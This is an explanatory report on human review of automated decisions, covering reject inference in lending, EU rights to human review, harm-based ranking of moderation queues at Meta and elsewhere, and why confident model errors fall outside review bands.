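Lenders use reject inference, a group of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, in the band that underwriters review. The underwriters approve 80, of whom eight default, and refuse 20. The simplest method applies the same 10% default rate to the refused applicants, which adds two defaults and leaves the overall rate at 10%.

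That is correct only if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded data are equally risky. If the underwriters refused people whose payslips didn't match their stated income, perhaps eight of the 20 would have defaulted, making the overall rate 16%. The repayment records of the 80 approved applicants are the same either way, so they can't show which figure is right. The better underwriters are at finding facts the score lacks, the less reliable this method becomes, unless they record those facts for the model to use.

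Other methods need different assumptions:

- The lender can assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score, for example by doubling their default rate. The size of the adjustment is largely a guess.
- A statistical selection model estimates the approval decision and the default risk together. It needs something that affects approval but not repayment, such as how strict a randomly assigned underwriter is, or else it relies heavily on the assumed shape of the data.
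- Credit bureau records may show how refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender. But some borrowed from nobody, and those who did may have had a different amount or interest rate.

The problem is worse below the automatic refusal cut-off, because the lender has no approved applicants with similar scores for comparison. It has to hope that the pattern among safer applicants also holds for riskier ones.

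### Lending to a few applicants below the cut-off

A more reliable approach is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the system would normally refuse and see whether they repay. In the example, lending to 30 of the 300 refused applicants would lose an expected $12,000, or $400 per loan. About six would default, which gives the lender a rough estimate of the default rate among all 300. Only about ten of the 30 would be seasonal workers, so to learn that seasonal workers are good customers, the lender would need a larger sample or one that included more of them.

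Lenders can reduce the cost by offering smaller loans or testing only applicants just below the cut-off. But smaller loans may be easier to repay, so the results may not apply to full-sized ones. Testing only near the cut-off helps a lender decide whether to move it slightly, but it would miss the seasonal workers if their scores were far below it.

Underwriters shouldn't choose the test applicants. If they approved the most promising 30, the lender would learn how well underwriters select borrowers but little about the other 270.

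The law also limits these tests. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, allows a loan only where the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the loan's obligations. This rule might allow a loan to an applicant with a 20% risk of default, but not to one with a 60% risk.

### Rights to human review in the EU

The same directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone on the basis of automated processing has to tell them so and explain how to contest the decision.

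Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Austria has done so through a new consumer credit act, according to Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). But two days after the deadline, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported that implementation still varied between countries. The directive does not cover mortgages.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the applicant has consented, but the applicant can still obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new directive is broader in one respect, because it also applies when automated processing is only part of the assessment.

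Mattassoglio, a law scholar at the University of Milan-Bicocca, discusses two rulings on credit scoring by the EU's Court of Justice. In SCHUFA (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Article 22) by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. In Dun & Bradstreet (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess them.

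Proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow.

The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed the compliance deadline for these systems to 2 December 2027 without changing the oversight requirement.

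A right to review doesn't give the reviewer new information, and a reviewer who only rereads the form and the score is in the same position as the specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment. The right to give one's own point of view is more promising, because a seasonal worker can explain an irregular income and send bank statements. These reviews also reach applicants far from the threshold, whom a review band leaves out. But only applicants who ask get one, so, as with rescoring in Texas, the share of successful challenges isn't an error rate. Each successful challenge still leads to a loan, and so to a repayment record for someone the system had refused.

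## Ranking cases by expected harm, with evidence from content moderation

A review band treats all errors as equally serious. That is reasonable for exam marks, where an error near a boundary usually loses a candidate one grade. On a social network, a mistake can delete a holiday photo or leave a death threat up. When harm varies this much, checking a decision that is probably right can prevent more harm than checking one that is probably wrong.

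### The ranking formula

A team can estimate how much harm each minute of review would prevent:

priority = (chance the decision is wrong × harm if it is wrong × chance that review prevents the harm) / minutes of review

Suppose a decision on a large insurance claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $2,000, and a ten-minute review has an 80% chance of preventing the loss. Its priority is 0.1 × 2,000 × 0.8 / 10, or $16 per minute. A decision on a small claim has a 40% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $100, and a three-minute review has a 90% chance of preventing the loss. Its priority is 0.4 × 100 × 0.9 / 3, or $12 per minute, so the large claim is reviewed first, even though its decision is much more likely to be right.

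Working down the list in this order is a good rule, but it doesn't always prevent the most harm. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes left. Case A takes six minutes and prevents 7 units of harm, while B and C take five minutes each and prevent 5 units each. A has the highest priority, but reviewing it leaves too little time for B or C, so the reviewer prevents 7 units instead of the 10 from reviewing both B and C. With hundreds of short reviews, the difference is small.

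In the example of 10,000 decisions, 20% in the band are wrong, compared with 1% outside it. If reviewers correct every error they see, they correct about 100 errors in 500 reviews in the band and about five in 500 reviews outside it. The table shows the harm prevented when an error in the band does one unit of harm.

| Harm done by an error outside the band | 500 reviews in the band | 500 reviews outside the band |
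|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 250 |

Cases outside the band rank above those inside it once an error outside does more than 20 times as much harm as one inside. Usually only some of the outside cases are that serious, and the team can pick them out. If 100 of the 9,000 would each do 50 units of harm if wrong, reviewing those 100 prevents about 50 units. The other 400 reviews, all in the band, prevent another 80, for a total of 130. Reviewing only the band would prevent 100.

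The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do by overturning correct decisions. A reviewer who overturns 1% of correct decisions would add about five errors in 500 reviews outside the band, as many as they corrected. Reviewing those cases is then worthwhile only if the errors the reviewer corrects are more harmful than the ones they introduce.

### Errors that a reviewer can correct

*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests whether it helps to rank answers by harm and ease of correction as well as by risk. The team created 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, from 120 facts in public collections of financial questions and scientific claims. They gave each of five kinds of error a harm score from 1 to 3 and a score from 0 to 1 for how easily a reviewer could correct it. A wrong number got the lowest harm score, 1, and the highest score for ease of correction, also 1, because the right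 number is in the source. An answer that exaggerated how widely a finding applied scored 2 for harm but only 0.09 for ease of correction, because the source may not point to a single right wording.

With a budget of 144 reviews, the team compared ranking cases by risk of error alone with ranking them by risk of error, harm and ease of correction. The team assumed that every review took the same time.

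| Ranking | Wrong answers nobody reviewed | Wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Risk, harm and ease of correction | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The first measure, the wrong-answer exposure ratio, barely differs between the two main rankings. It could not have fallen below 60%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers. But ranking by risk alone led to only about 43 corrections, compared with about 102 for the fuller formula. When the team made only 5% of the answers wrong, which is closer to many real systems, the gap in the share of wrong answers left uncorrected halved, with 63.2% for risk alone and 55.1% for the fuller formula.

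Errors that were easy to correct tended to be less harmful. The fuller formula left 67% of wrong answers unreviewed, weighted by harm score, compared with 55% under risk alone. In one detailed run, the fuller formula sent none of the 60 exaggerated answers to a reviewer.

The advantage also depends on scores that the team chose rather than measured. Each score for ease of correction is the product of two numbers, one for whether the evidence is available and one for whether it points to one clear fix. Raising both numbers by 0.2 for every kind of error made the fuller formula slightly worse than risk alone. This happened because the formula then ranked wrong conclusions, which have the highest harm score, above wrong numbers, and the test never counts a wrong conclusion as corrected. A real reviewer could withdraw such an answer or pass it to a specialist, which would protect the reader just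 as well. No human reviewers took part, so a team that wants to use the formula should first record how often its own reviewers fix each kind of error.

### Actions by AI agents

The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving answers. A shop's customer service agent is a hypothetical example.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
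| Draft a reply for staff to send | 10% | $5 | $0.50 |
| Refund a customer | 2% | $200 | $4 |
| Delete old customer records | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Someone who reviewed the least certain actions first would start with the draft replies and might never reach the deletion. The deletion matters most because nobody can undo it. If the shop could restore the records from a backup for $2,000, the deletion's expected harm would fall to $2, less than that of a refund. If the agent had no permission to delete records, the expected harm would fall to zero. Restricting an agent's permissions may therefore save more review time than making the agent somewhat more accurate.

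Whether an action can be reversed also determines when staff have to review it. They can check refunds at the end of the day if the bank still lets them cancel, but they have to check a deletion beforehand, so the agent has to wait. Staff also need to add up the harm from related actions, because a faulty agent that issues 500 wrong refunds of $200 does $100,000 of harm, although each refund ranks low by itself.

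### Removal thresholds and the order of the queue

Social networks face the same choice with far more cases. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. They write that platforms usually send a post to human review if its expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds, and remove it automatically if its expected harm is above the higher one.

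Posts in the band then join a queue. Facebook announced in November 2020 that it would rank posts for review by severity, spread and probability of violation, instead of reviewing them mainly in the order they arrived. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator for testing such rankings before a platform adopts them. The simulator groups queues by features such as severity and type of content, then orders the posts within a queue by a formula that can include the probability of each kind of violation. Changing one parameter can improve one result and worsen another, such as the share of reports that miss their deadline.

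The table ranks three invented posts by multiplying the three factors.

| Post | Chance of violation | Severity | Further views expected | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Threat against a family | 30% | 50 | 500 | 7,500 |
| Investment scam | 50% | 5 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The insult is the most likely to break the rules, but it comes last. Expected views affect the order of the queue more than they affect the removal threshold. If a post reaches ten times as many people, wrongly leaving it up and wrongly removing it each do about ten times as much harm. The best threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms, so it doesn't change, but a correct decision becomes about ten times as valuable.

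A queue like this finds only posts that were wrongly left up. While a post is up, the chance that it breaks the rules is also the chance that leaving it up is a mistake. For a removed post, the chance of a mistake is the chance that the post was harmless, so the same ranking would put the most doubtful removals last. Platforms need a separate way to find mistaken removals, and they rely largely on appeals.

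### Posts that spread while they wait

A review can prevent only a post's future views. Suppose a post gets 8,000 views in its first hour and half as many in each hour after that, for a total of about 16,000. Removing it after one hour prevents half of them, and removing it after three hours prevents an eighth. A post that had a million views yesterday may therefore be less urgent to review than one that has had 5,000 and is gaining 10,000 an hour.

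Nobody knows at first which posts will spread. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models this problem, treating the harm from delay as proportional to the views a post collects while it waits. In one of its examples, it is better to wait one period to find out whether a video is spreading quickly or slowly. The video gains a few views in that time, but the wait can save a reviewer from spending time on a video that hardly anyone would have watched.

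### Thresholds that respond to the backlog

One weakness of fixed thresholds, according to Lykouris and Weng, is that two types of post can have similar average harm but very different spreads. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm each and the other half do 1 unit of good. The average is zero, exactly on the borderline, and keeping or removing them all loses 0.5 units per post. In another type, 10% of posts do 20 units of harm each and 90% do 1 unit of good. The average harm is 1.1, so without review the platform should remove them all, which loses 0.9 units of good per post. Reviewing the second type is therefore worth almost twice as much, although its average is further from the borderline.

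Like Saketos and colleagues' queue of questions, a fixed band also does not adjust to the backlog. During a news event, a post may wait for review until people have stopped viewing it, while on a quiet night reviewers may have time for posts outside the band.

Lykouris and Weng's method compares two losses. The first is the expected loss if the model alone decides on the post, added up over the time people are likely to see it. The second is the delay that reviewing the post would cause for later ones, estimated from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. In simplified form, a post with an expected loss of 30 joins the review queue if fewer than 30 posts of its type are ahead of it, and otherwise the model's decision stands. When a reviewer is free, the system picks a post from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

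When posts stay in view for a long time, this method provably works much better than leaving everything to the model or sending everything to people. If that time becomes 100 times longer, the upper limit on the method's average loss, compared with an ideal use of the same reviewers, grows about tenfold, while the minimum loss for the two simpler policies grows a hundredfold. In simulations, the method also beat rules that ignored the backlog. The proofs assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

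When the system has to learn how harmful each type of post is, it also sends some posts to reviewers mainly to gather that information. To protect reviewers' time, it keeps no more than one of these posts in the queue at once.

### Meta's changes since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism and fraud, and would need more confidence before removing a post. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for someone to report the post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by more than 75%.

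That figure doesn't show that decisions became more accurate. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and 10% of the removals are wrong, it makes 100 mistakes. If it removes only 250 at the same error rate, it makes 75% fewer mistakes but also leaves up 675 violating posts that it would have removed before. Social Media Today made a similar objection and reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. Meta's estimates showed little change in the prevalence of most kinds of violating content. The estimate for bullying on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed this largely to changes in how reviewers labelled samples.

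Meta also began using language models to remove posts from the review queue if they clearly don't break the rules. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, this is meant to let reviewers spend their time on likelier violations. It helps if the models are right, but reviewers won't see the posts that the models wrongly clear.

In March 2026, Meta announced a larger change. It would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and reduce its use of outside contractors (Meta, 2026). In one early test, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says Meta compares each system with its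 most experienced reviewers before using it. Meta thus divides work between AI and people partly by the stakes of the decision, and no longer only by the model's confidence.

Wallace (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The company told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, but some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

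A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If people make 100 errors that each do one unit of harm, and models make 87, of which 82 do one unit and five do ten, the models' errors do 132 units of harm, compared with 100 for people's. Even a single wrong restriction can do serious harm. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on the afternoon of its national day of action, and administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

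In Brazil, President Lula's election campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures for the electoral court, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is a sensible use of the ranking formula, because these accounts are few and a mistake during an election is hard to repair. But a two-hour limit would not have prevented the No Kings suspension, which was over in 90 minutes. For some accounts, a person has to review the restriction before it takes effect, at least when the suspected violation isn't dangerous.

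Meta's overall figures can't reveal mistakes like these because they count every removal equally, whether it was a campaign announcement on election day or an old joke. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, so about one in 11 Facebook removals was wrong.

### Appeals and reversals in the EU

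The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU a right to challenge moderation decisions. Over its first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

As with rescored exams, people choose what to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed isn't an overall error rate. It is still useful for deciding what to review. If about 9% of Meta's removals are wrong and platforms reverse 30% of appealed decisions, an appeal roughly triples the chance that a reviewer will find a mistake. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different platforms, periods and kinds of decision.

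Users can also go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms, mainly Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The table, based on its *Transparency Report* (2026), shows its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 in cases where it could examine the content.

| What the user challenged | Approximate number of cases examined | Platform's decision overturned |
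|---|---|---|
| Post removed | 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Under 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,900 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Including these cases would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they don't show whether the platform was right. Most of these defaults involved suspended accounts, so the 35% figure for suspensions comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the disputes.

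These reviews also come after an average of 65 days, which is soon enough to restore someone's photographs or account, but most posts have reached nearly all their viewers by then. The centre's decisions aren't binding either, and it does not consistently hear whether platforms have carried them out. The chance that review prevents the harm, the third factor in the formula, is therefore low for a post that is spreading, however often the centre finds the platform was wrong.

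### Who decides what counts as harm

Ranking cases by harm requires a number for each kind of harm, and people disagree about those numbers. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how volunteer Reddit moderators said they worked through their queues. Some dealt with the most severe reports first, others with the oldest. One argued that users' reports should always come before posts flagged by software. Another advised new moderators to start with users' reports but personally started with the flagged posts. The study concluded that the order reflected moderators' goals and values.

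On a large platform, the company makes this choice for everyone. The European Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 were made under platforms' own rules rather than in response to reports of content illegal under EU or national law. Outsiders can seldom check how platforms turn those rules into priorities. Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems worked or how the companies tested them.

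Others press for different priorities. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, asked the company to prioritise AI-generated content when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). If the number of reviewers is fixed, moving those reports up the queue makes other reports wait longer.

Ranking by reach puts small groups at a disadvantage. In the table of three posts, the threat against a family ranks below the investment scam because only 500 more people are likely to see it. The threat would need a severity score above 333, instead of 50, to rank first. The harm from a threat depends mostly on who reads it, not on how many people do. Posts in a language with few speakers have the same disadvantage, since even a post that reaches all of them gets few views.

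Errors in the model's scores can make this worse. If a model gives violations in a minority language half the probability it should, they get half the priority they should, on top of any loss from their smaller audience. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but a system can cover a language without moderating it accurately. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board says language models could improve moderation in minority languages, but warns that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It calls for research on less common languages and on when to send cases to people.

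Appeals Centre Europe examined over 1,400 cases where a platform left up a post that someone had reported as hate speech, including attacks on Roma people, migrants and religious minorities. It overturned the platform's decision in 70% of them. Users and campaign groups chose these cases, so the rate for all reported hate speech could be much lower, but there are enough cases to show that many hate speech posts stay up even after a report.

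These problems don't justify going back to reviewing posts in order of arrival, which also assumes something about harm, that an hour's delay matters equally for every post. A written formula at least lets people debate the weights and lets a team test how much they matter. In the 10,000-decision example, people don't have to agree on whether a serious error outside the band does 50 or 500 times as much harm as one inside it, because any ratio above 20 leads to the same choice. The weights need more debate when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 20, such as 5 and 50.

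A platform can also protect small groups without deciding how much weight to give them. It can treat credible threats as urgent regardless of audience size, and reserve some reviews for each language or community. In the example, reserving 25 of the 500 reviews would mean correcting about five fewer errors in the band, a loss to be weighed against any harm the reserved reviews prevented.

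## Why errors far from the threshold escape review

Reviewing only close cases misses many wrong decisions, such as essays that AI marked too close to the middle, cancers in scans that received low scores, and loans refused to people who would have repaid them. A good model still makes some confident errors because it decides so many cases. Other confident errors happen because something is wrong with the score, the training data or the information the model receives, and these can be far more common than expected from the scores.

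### Most cases are far from the threshold

In the example of 10,000 decisions, the band holds 200 of the 290 errors. Suppose the cases outside the band increase from 9,000 to 99,000, with the same 1% error rate. These cases now contain 990 errors, or 83% of the total, and reviewing the whole band would still correct only 200. The model hasn't got worse, since a calibrated model that is 99% confident in each of 99,000 decisions should get about 990 wrong.

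*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify how news articles portray a person or organisation. On four sets of articles, 34% to 45% of the least confident tenth of predictions were wrong, compared with 8% to 20% of all predictions. The least confident tenth is therefore a good place to look for errors, but these figures imply that it held only 21% to 44% of them. The method that Zhang and colleagues built from models' past results did no better in this respect, with half the errors in the least confident fifth of its answers.

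Many mistakes can also go unnoticed when the error rate is low. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system whose automatic checker accepted 14,274 medical claims. An expert reviewed 100 of them and found five errors, none of which were invented facts. One claim gave a heart-rate limit of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After weighting the sample, the team estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, though the number could be anywhere from 95 to 963.

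### Overconfidence

An overconfident model is wrong more often than its scores imply. If the model assigns 99% confidence to all 99,000 cases outside the review band but gets only 90% of them right, it makes 9,900 errors there instead of 990, and the band is no wider.

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot can increase the number of confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 22,267 factual questions before and after this "post-training". The number of wrong answers given a probability of at least 95% increased 10- to 35-fold. For one model, Qwen3-8B, it rose from 50 to 1,768. Post-training also increased the number of confident right answers, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose from under 3% to 26%.

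Before post-training, a model asked about an obscure person usually spreads its probability over several possible answers. Post-training teaches it to favour the answers people prefer, and the usual method keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers even where the model has little knowledge to support either. The chat format explains part of the increase in confident errors, but without it the trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the originals.

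Larger models can be overconfident too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a low-effort setting, by asking it which of two answers was better. The model stated at least 90% confidence in 25% to 41% of its wrong verdicts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated its chance at 62% on average, but settled about 10% of them.

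In the worst case, stated confidence is useless for choosing what to review. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, and 21 were marked wrong. Reviewing every answer below 90% would have caught none of these errors. The true number of errors is probably lower, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers. Claude Fable 5 did much better on the same questions. When it stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time.

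### Unfamiliar inputs and changing populations

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs on photos that include no white dogs. Fur colour was a reliable clue in those photos, so the model confidently calls a white dog a cat. Researchers call such confident errors "unknown unknowns". A typical classifier measures how much better an input fits one class than another, not whether the input resembles its training data, so an unfamiliar input can get an extreme score.

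The same problem can affect people who are under-represented in the training data. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) found confident errors in models that predict which online students will succeed. If such a model wrongly predicts success, the instructor may not offer the student help.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite images with increasingly heavy simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but a confidence cut-off would still have let the models decide nearly every image. Neither rescaling the confidence scores nor averaging several models solved this problem. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

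A model's error rate can also rise when every input looks familiar but the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model gets 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard cases wrong above its confidence cut-off. If a tenth of these cases are hard, its error rate is 1.9%. If half are hard, the rate is 5.5% with the same model and cut-off. In tests reported in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a shift in the mix of questions caused a single cut-off to exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate cut-offs for different groups of questions prevented this in the most successful tests, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

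Confidence was also a poor warning of error at the ten other river stations where Yu and colleagues tried their Columbia River model. The model was wrong on at least a third of days at each station, but a rule based on its confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to reviewers. The team's check for unfamiliar data flagged all the days, but such a check compares only the inputs, so it can miss a change in what those inputs predict. For example, after a large factory announces that it will close, its employees' loan applications may look the same as last month's even though the risk of default has risen.

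### Wrong labels and missing facts

Suppose a lender trains its model to predict default within 12 months. A borrower who stops paying in month 18 counts as a good customer, so the model can confidently approve similar applicants and be perfectly calibrated for the outcome it learned. Neither a better measure of uncertainty nor a reviewer using the same 12-month definition would catch these errors.

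Labels can also be wrong. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), people checked a widely used collection of scanned documents and found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong. An automatic method that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions estimated that 2% to 6% were wrong, depending on the model, and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. A likely reason is that the models had learned some of the same mistakes from the training data.

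Other errors depend on facts the model never receives. Suppose 1,000 invoices look routine, but criminals have changed the bank details on ten of them. If nothing on the page distinguishes those ten, the right fraud score for every invoice is 1%. Phoning each supplier would identify the fraudulent invoices, but nobody makes that call for a score so low. Mou and colleagues point out that an expert with information the model lacks can outperform even the best possible model, but the expert has to see the case first.

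A model's confidence may not fall much when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini only a third of the frames from each video, and the model's confidence changed only modestly. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) proposes collecting extra information when a model is unsure, but its method assumes that confident predictions are correct. The paper argues that when important information is missing, the problem can't be solved without either that assumption or someone who can supply the right answers.

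### People who aim for a safe score

Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.80 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.80 to reviewers. A scammer who knows this has a reason to aim below 0.60, where no one reviews posts. The scammer can try 20 wordings and keep using the one that stays up longest. Honest users don't adjust their posts this way, so the review band fills with their borderline posts while the scams pass below it. Similarly, the loan officers who re-entered applicants' data until the applicants passed would only have had to move the scores slightly further to clear a known review band.

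A test by Li and colleagues suggests that presentation can mislead a model. When the wrong answer in a pair was more elaborately written, the decision model JEV was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. JEV's confidence also separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones less well on these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had similar styles. These were benchmark questions, not attempts by real users to get past a review rule, so the figures don't measure how often such attempts would succeed.

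A team can look for an unusual number of scores just outside the band, though this won't catch people who aim well past it. Keeping the cut-offs secret helps only until people work them out by trial and error.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that an institution could also exploit the rule by deliberately deferring people it would rather not serve and giving the model's uncertainty as the reason.

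### Abstention can leave some groups worse off

Confident errors may be concentrated in one group of people. The table shows an invented system that abstains on 2,000 of its 10,000 cases.

| | Wrong before abstention | Wrong among the cases it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (9,000 cases) | 450 (5%) | 72 of 7,200 (1%) |
| Group B (1,000 cases) | 200 (20%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) |
| Everyone | 650 (6.5%) | 252 of 8,000 (3.2%) |

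Abstaining on low-confidence decisions halves the overall error rate but raises the rate for group B. It removes most of group A's errors because they have low confidence. Most of group B's errors have high confidence, so abstention mainly removes correct decisions from that group.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this with real data. One test used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more. In another, on pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65%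 to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

More recent results are mixed. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested image models that aimed to decide about 80% of cases. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, one model was wrong on 28.1% of the cases it decided in its worst group, compared with 22.7% if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread without regard to group. On a second dataset, of objects in various settings, the worst group's error rate was not clearly higher than the equivalent figure. A different confidence score gave the bird groups more equal coverage but increased the overall error rate, and on the second dataset it raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 percentage points.

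*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested abstention on predictions of people's incomes. With ordinary abstention, the false-negative rates for white men and black women differed by 40 percentage points. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair cut the largest gap between groups to 20 points.

Groups can also be worse off if the model is less confident about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention isn't neutral, because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. Their members then get human decisions more often, which may be slower or less accurate. A team therefore needs to compare both coverage and error rates between groups.

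### How reviewing only close cases keeps errors hidden

How often reviewers agree with a model depends on which cases they see. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers checked data that a model had extracted from clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items in a separate random sample. Only the random sample gives an estimate of the error rate among the confident items, and with just 24 items, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

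Suppose the team in the 10,000-decision example reviews only the band, finds that 20% of those decisions are wrong, and retrains the model on the corrections. At the next review, 10% of the decisions in the band are wrong. Total errors have fallen from 290 to 190, but the 90 errors outside the band remain, and they now make up 47% of the total instead of 31%.

Retraining does little to fix those errors if the band contains no similar cases. If white dogs all score as obvious cats, none reach a reviewer, so the new training data contain no corrected white dogs. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* makes this point about active learning, which also selects cases the model is unsure about. Adding unreviewed decisions to the training data as if they were correct makes the problem worse, because the next model learns from the 90 errors.

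The team may also shrink the band because reviewers find fewer mistakes there. Complaints, later diagnoses and unpaid loans can still reveal some errors outside the band, but only those that someone notices and connects to the original decision.

### Would better scores or a wider band solve this?

Better confidence scores help if they change which cases rank as risky. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real systems with an ideal one that abstains on its wrong answers first. They traced the real systems' shortfall to five sources: cases that are inherently unpredictable, models that are too simple, poor ranking, limited data, and practical problems such as a change in the inputs.

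Ordinary recalibration rarely changes the ranking of cases by confidence, so a team that reviews the 500 least confident cases would still review mostly the same ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only methods that also used information about the input improved the ranking substantially, and changes in the data required a separate remedy.

Asking the same model again may not help either. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had answered confidently but wrongly, 68% of the errors recurred as the same false answer. A measure of disagreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 afterwards, barely better than chance. Their change to the training helped more, cutting confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

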